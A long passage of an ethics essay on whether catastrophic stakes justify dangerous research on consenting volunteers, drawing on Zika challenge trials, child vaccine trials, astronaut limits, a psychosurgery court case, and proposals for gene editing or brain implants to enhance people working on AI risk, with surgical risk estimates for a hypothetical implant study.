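Section 46.111 is about risks to participants, so it gives committees little help when a study endangers other people. This was a central problem in 2016, when two US government research institutes received a proposal to infect volunteers with Zika virus and test a vaccine. They asked an independent panel whether such a trial could be ethical. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), concluded that it could be, but that it was too early to run one.

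The panel worried less about the known risks to volunteers than about harms that nobody had yet identified and about people outside the trial. It considered the known risks comparable to those of early drug trials, in which about 0.3% of healthy volunteers have a serious adverse event. Zika causes Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, in roughly 1 or 2 of every 10,000 people it infects.

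A volunteer cannot consent on behalf of a future sexual partner or a fetus, so the panel wanted researchers to reduce the risk to such people to nearly zero. Researchers had detected the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, while most challenge trials isolate volunteers for no more than ten days. In a US registry, 6% of infected pregnant women had a fetus or infant with birth defects, and a Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42%.

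Shah and colleagues also examined three possible reasons for the trial. They judged learning about the disease too weak a reason, because animal studies and observation of patients could provide much of the same knowledge. Speeding up a vaccine was a better reason, but the panel found no sign that funders or regulators would wait for the results before making decisions. For other diseases, a challenge trial had shortened the development of one dengue vaccine by an estimated 18 months, but a malaria vaccine that looked promising in challenge trials did less well in the field. The strongest reason was that the epidemic might fade before field trials could test a vaccine, but this had not happened yet.

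The panel required experts to believe that a challenge trial was the best way to answer the question. Requiring it to be the *only* way seemed too strict when a vaccine was urgent.

The report is less clear about upper limits on risk. Shah and colleagues would rule out challenge trials with Ebola on safety grounds, whatever their social value. Yet they suggest that if Zika spread uncontrollably in many more regions, the threat might justify "extraordinary risks in research". Both sides of the dispute about premise 5 could quote the report. The panel included Franklin Miller, who with Joffe had rejected a fixed ceiling on risk.

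Two investigators who had been planning a trial were angry, and one said that the panel had "slammed the door on progress". Miller and another panel member replied in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that the panel had no authority over any particular study and had judged only the situation in February 2017. Anna Durbin, who later led the first trial, told IRB Advisor that more than 40,000 travel-related cases had led to only about 40 sexual transmissions. That is about one in 1,000, though doctors may have missed some. She agreed that there was little good data on how long people shed infectious virus.

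The Zika epidemic faded, and large field trials became impossible. *Advancing Hookworm and Zika Vaccines with 'Controlled Human Infections'* (Davis, 2023) reports that US authorities and the World Health Organization reviewed the idea of deliberately infecting volunteers at length before Durbin's trial. All 20 women who received the virus became infected and had only mild illness. They stayed in a clinic until they were free of the virus and agreed to keep using effective contraception for two months.

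According to CenterWatch's *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models*, the researchers planned to enrol up to 56 people, starting with women. The panel had suggested enrolling women because researchers could then get consent from the person who might become pregnant. A more recent meeting report, *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, states that women and men tolerated both strains well. A registry record on Syfrah lists a second trial, completed in September 2025, in which researchers gave Zika to people who had received a dengue vaccine.

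The panel deserves credit for stating what would change its mind, but it underestimated the risk that the field trials would fail. Supporters of COVID-19 challenge trials made the opposite mistake by expecting too little of the COVID-19 field trials. A committee that applies premise 3 can therefore err in either direction, and refusing a study can cause years of delay.

### Vaccines for an attack that may never come

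US rules are much stricter for children, who cannot consent. If a study offers a child no benefit, a local committee can normally approve it only if the risk is no more than slightly above minimal. A riskier study may go to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who consults experts and the public. The study must address a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, so the rules seem to allow more risk for a more important purpose.

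In 2002, researchers proposed giving an old smallpox vaccine to about 40 children aged two to five, some of whom would receive a diluted dose. The vaccine occasionally caused serious complications. Smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories, so the vaccine could benefit the children only if someone released the virus. Experts commented on the proposal during a national review, but the trial never took place.

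In 2013, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues considered a similar question about anthrax vaccine. Officials feared that after an attack doctors would have to give children a vaccine that nobody had tested on children. The commission wanted researchers to start with the youngest adults and move to slightly younger groups only if the evidence showed the risk was low enough. It said a trial before any attack should carry minimal risk or, after national review, at most a little more.

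The commission also advised preparing a study that could begin after an attack. Such a study would be easier to justify because the injection might then save a child's life, whereas before an attack it exposes a healthy child to risk with almost no expected benefit. Waiting is not an option for every catastrophe, because research on preventing human extinction has to be done beforehand.

A large anthrax attack could kill thousands of children, but the commission did not raise its limit on risk in proportion. Defenders of the argument from catastrophe can accept this because they too require consent, and a parent's permission for a child to join a study does not extend to volunteering the child's life for the benefit of strangers.

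### Astronauts

NASA limits the harm that a mission may do to astronauts' health, for example through radiation. Long missions, such as a flight to Mars, would probably exceed some of these limits, so NASA asked for advice. In the Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), a committee rejected relaxing the limits just so that a mission could go ahead, which it considered arbitrary. It also rejected looser limits for long missions alone, because nobody had given a compelling reason why those crews should face more danger than others.

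The committee would allow only rare exceptions, decided one mission at a time. It suggested that NASA ask whether a mission has exceptional social value, is urgent, would benefit many people and is better than other ways of achieving the same objectives. NASA would also have to keep harm to a minimum, make sure astronauts' decisions were informed and voluntary, and give them lifelong health care.

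These conditions resemble premises 2 to 4, although the mission does not have to avert a catastrophe. Unlike Jonas's emergency exception, this one could not easily become the normal rule, because NASA must make the case again for each mission that would exceed the ordinary limit. But the committee did not say how far an exception could go, and its report gives no numerical limit that would rule out a mission with a 50% chance of death for the crew.

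The Institute of Medicine committee thought that NASA should not leave the decision entirely to astronauts, even though they are about as well informed as volunteers can be. Astronauts train for years, receive regular updates about risks and share the purpose of the mission. But their profession attracts people who accept danger, and they may feel pressure to agree because few are chosen to fly. Under NASA's procedures at the time, an astronaut who declined to take part in research on a flight could lose their place on it. NASA also has its own reasons for wanting a mission to go ahead, so the committee told it to seek independent advice.

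The report was only advice. In 2022 NASA adopted a career radiation limit of 600 millisieverts for all astronauts. A crewed mission to Mars would probably expose astronauts to more than that, so NASA would still need an exception of the kind the committee described.

### A confined patient and experimental brain surgery

In 1972, two doctors in Michigan planned to compare brain surgery with a hormone-suppressing drug as ways to control violent behaviour. They hoped to enrol 24 men from state mental hospitals but found only one suitable candidate for the surgery. The man, called John Doe in the court records, had spent 17 years in a hospital. Prosecutors had charged him with murder and rape, but he had never stood trial. He and his parents signed a consent form. One of the doctors had set up two committees to review the plan. One approved the science, and the other approved the validity of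 Doe's consent.

A lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz alerted a newspaper and went to court. The state withdrew the study's funding, and the judges ordered Doe's release because his detention was unconstitutional. They then considered whether anyone in his position could consent to such an operation. In the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), they held that an involuntarily detained mental patient could not, for three reasons:

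1. Capacity: after years in which staff make nearly every decision, a patient is less able to make one as serious as this.
2. Knowledge: scientists understood so little about the surgery that nobody could give a patient the facts.
3. Voluntariness: a patient's release might depend on cooperating with the people who asked for consent.

The last reason is the most convincing. Doe testified that he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative, and he needed the hospital's permission even to have a lamp in his room. The argument about knowledge is too broad, because it would also prevent a free and healthy person from joining the first trial of anything poorly understood. The doctors' side pointed out that 13 other patients had written to say they did not want the surgery, which suggests that confined people could refuse. The judges called this irrelevant, and they had a point,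 since some patients' refusals do not show that the others agreed freely.

Some of the judges' reasoning also applies to people who are not confined. They noted that nobody may consent to their own murder or mayhem, and that the state can sometimes withhold the power to consent to a medical procedure. This resembles Segal and Wendler's claim that consent cannot make every harm permissible. The judges also thought that an experiment's risk must be relatively low when the participant's life is not already in danger. Taken literally, that would rule out near-lethal research on healthy volunteers, but the judges did not have to decide that question.

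In *Aden v. Younger*, a California appeal court later called the Michigan decision "instructive and persuasive". According to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), the national commission that went on to write the Belmont Report recommended extra safeguards for confined people rather than a complete ban. It also recommended that surgeons use psychosurgery only to meet the health needs of the individual patient. An operation on a healthy volunteer for the sake of humanity would not meet that condition, however freely the person agreed.

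### When there is no disease to treat

The Common Rule does not require a participant's benefit to be medical. A committee may therefore count a better memory as a benefit, but it still has to decide how much risk that benefit justifies. Many people assume that enhancement research should involve less risk than treatment research, because healthy people have more to lose.

The legal scholars Maxwell Mehlman and Jessica Berg objected to this assumption in 2008, arguing that some enhancements may be worth more than some treatments. A large boost to normal intelligence, for instance, might be more valuable than a cure for a minor skin irritation. Erler and Müller (2021), in *The Ethics of Biomedical Military Research*, agree but point out that this does not show that healthy people should face as much risk as patients when the benefits are similar.

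Soldiers complicate the comparison because an enhancement might protect them in battle. An artificial lung that increased a healthy soldier's endurance could make the soldier less likely to be captured or shot. A committee could count this protection as a benefit if the test took place in combat, but not if the soldier stayed at a base. A volunteer whose enhancement might help prevent extinction is usually like the soldier at a base, since the study itself would give that person little extra protection.

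Erler and Müller suggest a safer way to test some invasive enhancements. A brain implant that lets its user control a drone by thought would give a paralysed person and a healthy one the same new ability. The operation might be equally dangerous for both, but the paralysed person would also regain some independence. If scientists can learn the same thing from either volunteer, a committee should prefer the one with more to gain, and Premise 3 would then fail for a study on healthy people.

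This does not work for every device. Someone with a damaged memory might need stronger stimulation than a healthy person to perform as well, and the added risk could cancel out the advantage. Patients may also feel more pressure to take part because they need treatment. Erler and Müller therefore insist that anyone who declines must still receive the best ordinary treatment. They also want a limit on risk that no benefit could override, and leave the number to experts.

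Erler and Müller also discuss the larger danger that military enhancement could start an arms race and make wars worse for civilians. This is a long-range effect of applying research findings, so a committee that follows section 46.111 should not count it as a research risk. Erler and Müller hope for international agreements, but they admit that a country may find it dangerous to hold back while its rivals go ahead. If committees may not consider the arms race and no agreement exists, nobody is responsible for stopping a study that would contribute to it.

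### How much these decisions count

The most common objection is that a safer route was available. The Zika panel preferred field trials, the anthrax commission wanted evidence from adults first, and the Michigan judges complained that researchers had not exhausted animal experiments. These reviewers did not have to decide whether a large enough benefit could justify any risk, because they thought researchers could pursue the benefit more safely.

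They also wanted someone other than the researchers to judge the study. John Doe's case shows that having several reviewers is not enough. His two committees, whose members included a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the operation, but three judges found that he could not validly consent to it.

None of these decisions binds a committee reviewing a new proposal. Committees rarely publish their reasoning, and they don't have to follow one another. The Michigan judgment came from a trial court, so other courts can reject it. The Zika panel and the national commissions could only advise. Their advice can still have a large effect if funders listen to it, as the Zika investigators understood.

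### Who can stop a privately funded study

The Common Rule applies mainly to research that a federal department conducts or pays for. A company that uses its own money often doesn't have to follow it, although some states have laws that cover some of this research. Maryland, for example, requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over trials of drugs, medical devices and gene therapies, however they are funded. US law defines drugs and devices to include products meant to affect the structure or function of the body, so the FDA's rules can cover an implant that does not treat a disease. A company that wants to test a risky implant needs approval from both a review committee and the FDA. For a gene therapy, the FDA has 30 days to object before the trial may start. The agency can stop a trial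 that exposes people to unreasonable and significant risk, but as Shah and colleagues note, its regulations do not define those words.

The FDA's rules for review committees contain the same clause about long-range effects. A private study of an enhancement that might make a catastrophe more likely could therefore pass review under both sets of rules without anyone having to count that danger as a risk. Embryo editing is a special case because, since late 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to prevent the FDA from considering any trial that would produce a genetically modified baby.

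Some experiments may fall outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's authority. The FDA does not generally regulate surgery itself, so a surgeon with private money could try a new operation using ordinary instruments. State medical boards and courts could intervene, but usually only after someone had been hurt. A company can also choose which commercial review committee to pay, and may try another if the first refuses.

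In 2025 Montana passed a law that allows licensed clinics to offer drugs that have completed only the first phase of human testing. The law concerns treatment rather than research. Federal rules still apply, so it is unclear how much the clinics will be able to do.

Researchers can also avoid review by leaving the country. In 2016 the American microbiologist William Halford tested a live herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without approval from the FDA or a US review committee. Most of the participants had flown in for the injections. The island's government later said that nobody had told it about the trial.

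Companies that hope to sell a product in the United States have a reason not to run trials abroad without independent ethical review, because the FDA can reject the data. That incentive would have little effect on a group that wanted to enhance a few scientists so they could work on preventing a catastrophe, since the group would have nothing to sell.

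## Enhancement and brain-implant proposals tied to AI risk

Several writers on AI risk want to make people more intelligent so that someone can prevent an AI catastrophe. The founders of two companies have presented brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which link brain activity to a computer, as a way for people to keep up with AI. Hardly anyone in either group asks for a near-lethal trial. Their proposals matter here because both groups claim that there is a threat, that it can be reduced and that time is short, which is roughly what premises 1 to 3 of the argument from catastrophe require.

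### Why smarter people might help

The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 warned people to distrust their own claims of necessity. In a 2023 interview, he said that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on enhancing human intelligence. He did not expect this to happen, and called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", an American football term for a desperate long throw. His other examples included using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising. He later discussed enhancement with the podcast host Daniel Faggella in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

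A fuller version is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page *Why would making humans smarter help?* reasons roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds an AI far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone unless researchers first solve the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system want what its makers intend.
2. Today's researchers are nowhere near a solution, and they cannot reliably tell a good solution from a bad one.
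3. They cannot give the problem to an AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
4. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might solve it, and they would start with ordinary human motives.
5. Humanity should therefore stop building more powerful AI and use the time to enhance human intelligence, among other things.

The second step relies on a comparison with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake about superhuman AI might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would know when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, but he also spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that failed. Ability at his level therefore doesn't protect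 anyone from a wrong idea, and nobody has observed people well above that level.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. Researchers may be able to use AI on parts of the problem where they can check the answers, such as mathematical proofs or experiments on weaker systems. If that is enough, the premise fails, because they have a safer route than experimenting on people.

Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement one of several strategies worth funding. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, is convinced it is the only way forward. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of having many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so a world of 8 billion people probably contains none.

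His essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the danger from AI. Making people less intelligent would presumably not make them safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help.

Benson-Tilsen does not regard this as a proof, and in a later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he describes a good reply. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so they could work less well after a rapid change in either direction. It might then be no coincidence that the present level is the safest for now.

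He also argues that good results take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, people can try many times to build a powerful AI but may get only one chance to build a safe one, so safety depends more on good theory than on trial and error. This is a reason to think that intelligence helps careful people most, but it does not show that more people would choose to be careful.

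He also argues that enhanced people could cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken the case for building AI to do the same. Companies might still build AI if they expected it to be cheaper than enhanced people and available sooner. Benson-Tilsen says he relies partly on Yudkowsky's judgement, so their views are not two independent pieces of evidence.

### What the proponents say about danger and volunteers

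Someone can want enhancement research without accepting premise 5, and most of these writers say little about risk to participants. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky suggested scanning and simulating human brains. He called this quite dangerous, though less deadly than AI, and did not say who should bear the danger.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* comes closer to arguing from catastrophe. It says that the "practical and ethical issues" of enhancement have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone, if no other solution seems as promising. But it describes modest enhancement as not particularly drastic, recommends raising intelligence slowly in people who are visibly altruistic, and does not discuss research volunteers. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites scientists, investors and policymakers to get in touch. It asks for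 research and for regulations that favour innovation, but does not ask for research subjects.

Benson-Tilsen prefers embryo editing because he thinks it is the method that will work. He lists the baby's inability to consent as a problem, whereas adults can consent to the other methods. Embryo editing therefore falls outside the argument that catastrophic stakes justify dangerous research on consenting people. One of his methods for adults is transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into the brain. He calls the surgery complex and risky, and doesn't say that the stakes justify the risk.

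The most detailed plan for adults is in GeneSmith and kman's *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), which proposes testing in this order:

1. Cultured cells.
2. Mice.
3. Cows, whose milk production would show whether changing many genes in an adult animal can change a trait.
4. Chimpanzees, possibly at the same time as the cows.
5. People with a serious brain disease, such as Alzheimer's or depression.
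6. Healthy people who want to be more intelligent, provided that nobody in the earlier treatment group is dying or getting seriously ill.

GeneSmith and kman accept that researchers might skip a step, but not all the animal testing. This is far more cautious than premise 5 requires, even though they believe everyone's life depends on alignment research. Like the Zika panel and the anthrax commission, they look for a safer route first.

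A comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post in favour of brain-computer interfaces, is closer to the argument from catastrophe. The commenter wrote that, given the stakes, gene therapy for intelligence is "totally worth trying" and that "we need" people willing to try interventions others consider too risky. Like the 2010 remark about ends and means, this was a quick comment in an online discussion, and it is unclear how much risk the writer had in mind.

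### Editing genes in an adult brain

According to GeneSmith and kman, between 10,000 and 24,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points on average. They propose changing hundreds or thousands of the variants that lower intelligence into the versions that raise it. They would use base editors, which convert one letter of DNA into another, and prime editors, which write in a short new sequence. The original CRISPR tool cuts both strands of the DNA, which can kill the cell, and the newer editors avoid this.

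Doctors would inject a vein with tiny bubbles of fat like those that carry the active ingredient in some COVID-19 vaccines. A molecule on the surface of each bubble would help it cross from the blood into the brain. Each bubble would contain instructions for making a gene editor and a guide to lead it to its target. Brain cells would take up the bubbles and make the editor, which would change the cells' DNA. Doctors could then repeat the process with another hundred targets.

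GeneSmith and kman expect an adult to get only about a fifth of the benefit that perfect edits would bring in an embryo. They assume that half of the edits succeed, and that each has half its usual effect because some genes matter only while the brain is developing. The editors can reach 90% of the variants, 98% of the variants are in regions that are safe to change, and errors cancel 5% of the benefit:

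*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21*

They thought perfect editing of an embryo using the data available in 2023 would add at most about 30 IQ points, which implies about six for an adult. The larger gains they hope for depend on better data. Scientists had looked for the relevant variants in about 135,000 people. With data on 3 million, the model predicts that 2,500 edits could add more than 100 points to an adult's IQ.

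That prediction is very uncertain. The same model predicts an IQ of about 900 for someone with every favourable variant, a figure GeneSmith and kman do not believe. The model also relies on differences between people who had their variants from conception. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain from adult editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. By his figures, adult editing could produce the people he wants only if it started with people already four standard deviations above average, about one in 30,000.

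The main hazard is that a gene editor may change the wrong piece of DNA. As a hypothetical example, if each edit had a 0.1% chance of doing damage elsewhere in the same cell, 2,500 edits would damage 92% of cells. GeneSmith and kman point out that a typical neuron in a 45-year-old already has about 1,500 random mutations and usually still works, but they accept that editing errors are more likely than natural mutations to fall in regions that matter.

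Repeated doses could also provoke a dangerous immune reaction. Different cells would receive different sets of edits, and nobody knows whether those cells would still work well together. Some of the genes affect brain size, so changing them might make the brain grow inside a skull that can no longer expand. GeneSmith and kman also mention cancer and, more speculatively, memory loss.

The edits doctors have tried in people are much simpler. GeneSmith and kman found 17 clinical trials of CRISPR-based editing, but none that targeted several genes. They missed at least one, in which University of Pennsylvania researchers edited three genes in immune cells outside the body and returned the cells to cancer patients. GeneSmith and kman had high hopes for VERVE-101, a base editor that targeted a cholesterol gene in the liver. In April 2024 its developer stopped enrolling people after a participant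 had abnormal liver tests and a low platelet count, and turned to a version carried in a different lipid particle.

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease three doses of a base editor designed for him, and he improved. This was impressive evidence that repeated doses can work, but the doctors were correcting one mutation in the liver, not thousands of variants in the brain. In 2023, GeneSmith and kman gave themselves a 10% chance of having a therapy ready for human testing within five years.

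### How an implant might enhance thinking

Existing BCIs do not make their users more intelligent. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine article by Vance, describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes detect signals from nearby neurons. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software translates the signals into cursor movements.

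Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would make someone much better at solving hard problems, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals to help a person think. He is more interested in using electrodes to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue. White matter, the fibres that carry signals over longer distances, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres take a lot of the body's resources to maintain, so they must be useful, and adding more connections between distant areas might improve thinking.

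This would probably take more than a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Connecting two people's brains might take a hundredth as many, but Benson-Tilsen isn't sure it would make either person better at solving problems. His estimates are guesses, and he calls his summary a "table of made-up numbers".

He also warns that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each connection killed ten neurons, a million connections would kill 10 million of the roughly 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, or less than 0.1%. The number of dead cells may matter less than their location, since the losses would be concentrated in the areas the implant was supposed to improve. Each insertion could also cause bleeding.

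### What the companies promise and what they test

Musk said in 2019 that a brain-computer interface could give people the option of merging with AI so they would not be left behind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, partly from OpenAI. The company wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, which might avoid much of the damage electrodes cause. The work was still early research when the company launched.

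Neuralink's trials have a different, medical purpose. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one for people who cannot move their arms and legs because of a spinal cord injury or ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. Participants try to control a computer or a robotic arm. Another trial is meant to turn the thoughts of people with severe speech impairments into words, and the company plans a third for people with impaired vision. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that people have used such systems at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation.

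In November 2026 Neuralink announced that US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial of its experimental brain implant, which would test whether the device is safe and effective enough to sell. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then. The company did not say how many people would join the new trial or how long it would last.

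Some results already go beyond restoring lost abilities. In *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, Jin (2026) reports that Neuralink users can now move a cursor faster than healthy people. This might attract healthy customers to the implant, but moving a cursor faster does not mean having better ideas. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which greatly exaggerates what the device does.

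The record on complications is incomplete. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, many of the threads pulled out of his brain, and he lost some control of the cursor until engineers adjusted the software. According to The Drey Dossier, a commentary newsletter, Neuralink had not published a peer-reviewed paper on its human results by 1 December 2026. Without one, outsiders have to rely mostly on what the company and its participants choose to report. Thirty people is also a small sample. Even if none of the first 30 had a brain haemorrhage, the true risk could be nearly 10%.

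Other groups have published more. In 2023 BrainGate, an academic research group, reported on 14 people who had kept their electrodes in for more than two years on average. They had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common problem was irritated skin around a connector on the scalp. Nobody had a brain infection, and the device did not kill or permanently disable anyone. Neuralink's implant has no connector through the skin but uses more electrodes, so these figures are only a rough guide to its risks. Another company, Synchron, threads its device through a blood vessel and had implanted it in ten people by 2025. This avoids opening the skull, but the device picks up less detailed signals.

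Everyone in these trials had a serious disability, so the device offered them a benefit to offset the risk. Arbaugh wanted to play video games again and to help other people, and he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. A healthy volunteer could also want to help others or become a cyborg, but wouldn't need an implant to play video games. In September 2025, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said he could imagine an otherwise healthy person receiving an implant within three or four years.

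### Would enhancement come in time?

*We have to Upgrade* estimated in 2023 that people would need about 15 years to upgrade themselves but would lose control of AI in about six. Some readers thought 15 years was too optimistic. One commented that if scientists already had a method that worked in chimpanzees, adapting it and testing it on people would probably take that long.

In another reply, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that BCIs could not keep people competitive with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while human brains stayed much the same. A faster connection between AI and the brain would not help much, since people would still be limited by how fast they think. He thought enhancement could help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first advanced systems. An AI that was really trying to help could then quickly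 develop better enhancements, which is a reason to postpone dangerous experiments.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* accepts the objection about time, saying that enhancement cannot work alongside an AI race because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI companies must be shut down first.

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that speeding up enhancement helps if the AI might arrive late. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 40 years, and enhanced researchers would otherwise be ready in 30. Getting them ready five years sooner raises the chance that they are ready before the AI arrives from 25% to 37.5%. But if dangerous AI is almost certain to arrive within ten years, having them ready five years sooner makes almost no difference.

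Both possibilities weaken the case for near-lethal trials. If governments do not stop the race, enhancement will probably come too late to matter. If they stop it for several decades, researchers have time for animal studies and small, careful trials. A defender of dangerous trials needs a scenario between these two, such as a pause that is likely to collapse in 15 years when safe development would take 20. That could happen, but the defender would have to show that riskier trials would save those five years. Supporters of COVID-19 challenge trials found it hard to predict a much shorter timetable.

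### Helping the wrong research

Benson-Tilsen devotes most of *HIA and X-risk part 2* to the objection that enhanced people might choose to build more powerful AI. AI companies offer high pay and status, and their researchers can divide the work, run experiments and quickly see what succeeds. Alignment researchers get much less feedback and often have to understand one idea before they can start on the next. Regulation depends less on brilliant ideas than on persuading people, which takes time. Extra intelligence may therefore speed up AI development more than it speeds up protection against AI.

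Enhancement might not be enough even if it sped up AI development and alignment research equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement makes both kinds of research 20% faster, dangerous AI arrives after about 17 years and the solution after 25. The solution still comes too late, and people have about three fewer years before dangerous AI arrives.

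In his earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that more intelligent AI researchers would be more likely to see the danger and stop. People easily ignore a threat that seems abstract, but a better understanding can make it feel concrete. For example, you would pull your arm away from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive person, even though you cannot see the virus. He also thinks AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously smarter than they were.

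This is possible, but the evidence from people who are already very intelligent is not encouraging. A commenter on the later essay pointed out that millions of people probably have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with good judgement about what matters most. Many of them may instead disagree with proponents about the danger, but proponents cannot assume that enhanced people would agree with them.

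An experiment could enrol only people who already work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and morally fraught, but the first trial of a new method would be small. Choosing the volunteers would weaken the objection but not remove it, since other people could use the method once the trial showed it worked. He also worries that people who enhance themselves may be unusually reckless or overconfident. A trial with a high risk of death would probably attract even more people like that, who may not be the right people to trust with decisions about AI.

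### Implants and repression

BCIs might also help a government control its citizens. Shulman suggested that American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. If an implant could do that, a dictator could use one to test the loyalty of officials or prisoners. A government that nobody could plot against might last a very long time, and some writers on existential risk count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe in itself.

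Current implants would be poor tools for this, because they mostly detect attempts to move or speak, and the user has to cooperate while the software learns their signals. But both limits are weakening. In 2025, Stanford researchers decoded some sentences that people with implants had only imagined saying. Jin reports that Neuralink has made calibration several times faster by training AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals. The Stanford team also showed that a device can ignore inner speech until the user thinks of a password. This protects people from accidental eavesdropping, but not from a government that controls the software.

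Proponents can reply that governments already have cheaper ways to watch people and cannot easily perform brain surgery on a whole population. That is a fair answer for implants that require opening the skull, but it would be less convincing for the kind of device Merge Labs hopes to build, because a BCI that is safer for volunteers is also easier to impose on everyone else. Volunteers who consent to surgery in an early trial cannot consent on behalf of people who might later be forced to use devices that the trial makes possible.

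## Testing a brain-implant study on healthy volunteers

Suppose twenty healthy AI safety researchers volunteer for a brain implant meant to improve their reasoning. A surgeon places a lead, a thin wire carrying electrodes, in each half of each volunteer's brain. The research team switches on the implants of ten randomly chosen volunteers and, after six months, compares their reasoning with that of the other ten. It then switches on the remaining implants. After a year, each volunteer may keep the implant or ask a surgeon to remove it.

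The study is hypothetical, but we can estimate its surgical risks from the thousands of patients who have already had electrodes put into their brains. This gives us some real numbers to use as we work through the five premises of the argument from catastrophe.

### How dangerous the operation would be

The closest large body of evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, which doctors use mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. *Comprehensive characterization of intracranial hemorrhage in deep brain stimulation* (Cheyuo, Vetkas and colleagues, 2024) pooled 63 studies with 13,056 patients. About 2.9% had bleeding in the brain, which caused symptoms in roughly half of them, and 0.4% of all patients died from any cause. *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* cites a pooled infection rate of 5.0%. *Subthalamic and pallidal deep brain stimulation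 for Parkinson's disease* gives a median of 1.65% for bleeding that left a permanent neurological deficit.

Surgeons also place temporary electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. *Is SEEG safe?* (Mullin, Shriver and colleagues, 2016) found lower rates of harm for these electrodes. The table shows both sets of risks and the chance that at least one of the twenty volunteers would suffer each harm.

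| Harm | Long-term leads, per person | Long-term leads, at least one of 20 | Temporary electrodes, per person | Temporary electrodes, at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 2.9% | 44% | 1.0% | 18% |
| Infection | 5.0% | 64% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Permanent deficit from bleeding | 1.65% | 28% | no pooled figure | no pooled figure |
| Death | 0.4% | 8% | 0.3% | 6% |

With long-term leads, any one volunteer would probably be unharmed. But among all the volunteers, the team should expect about one infection, and the chance that at least one person is left with a permanent deficit is more than one in four.

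The figure for permanent deficits is probably too high, because it exceeds the rate of all symptomatic bleeding in Cheyuo and colleagues' data, about 1.4%. Healthy volunteers should also do better than Parkinson's patients, who are typically older and have more vascular disease, as *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* points out. In *Intracranial Bleeding in Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery* (2023), the patients who bled were on average five years older than the others. Deaths may be rarer too. *Deep brain stimulation in PD* cites a 0.15% rate of surgery-related deaths in hospital, which would mean a 3% chance that one of the twenty volunteers dies.

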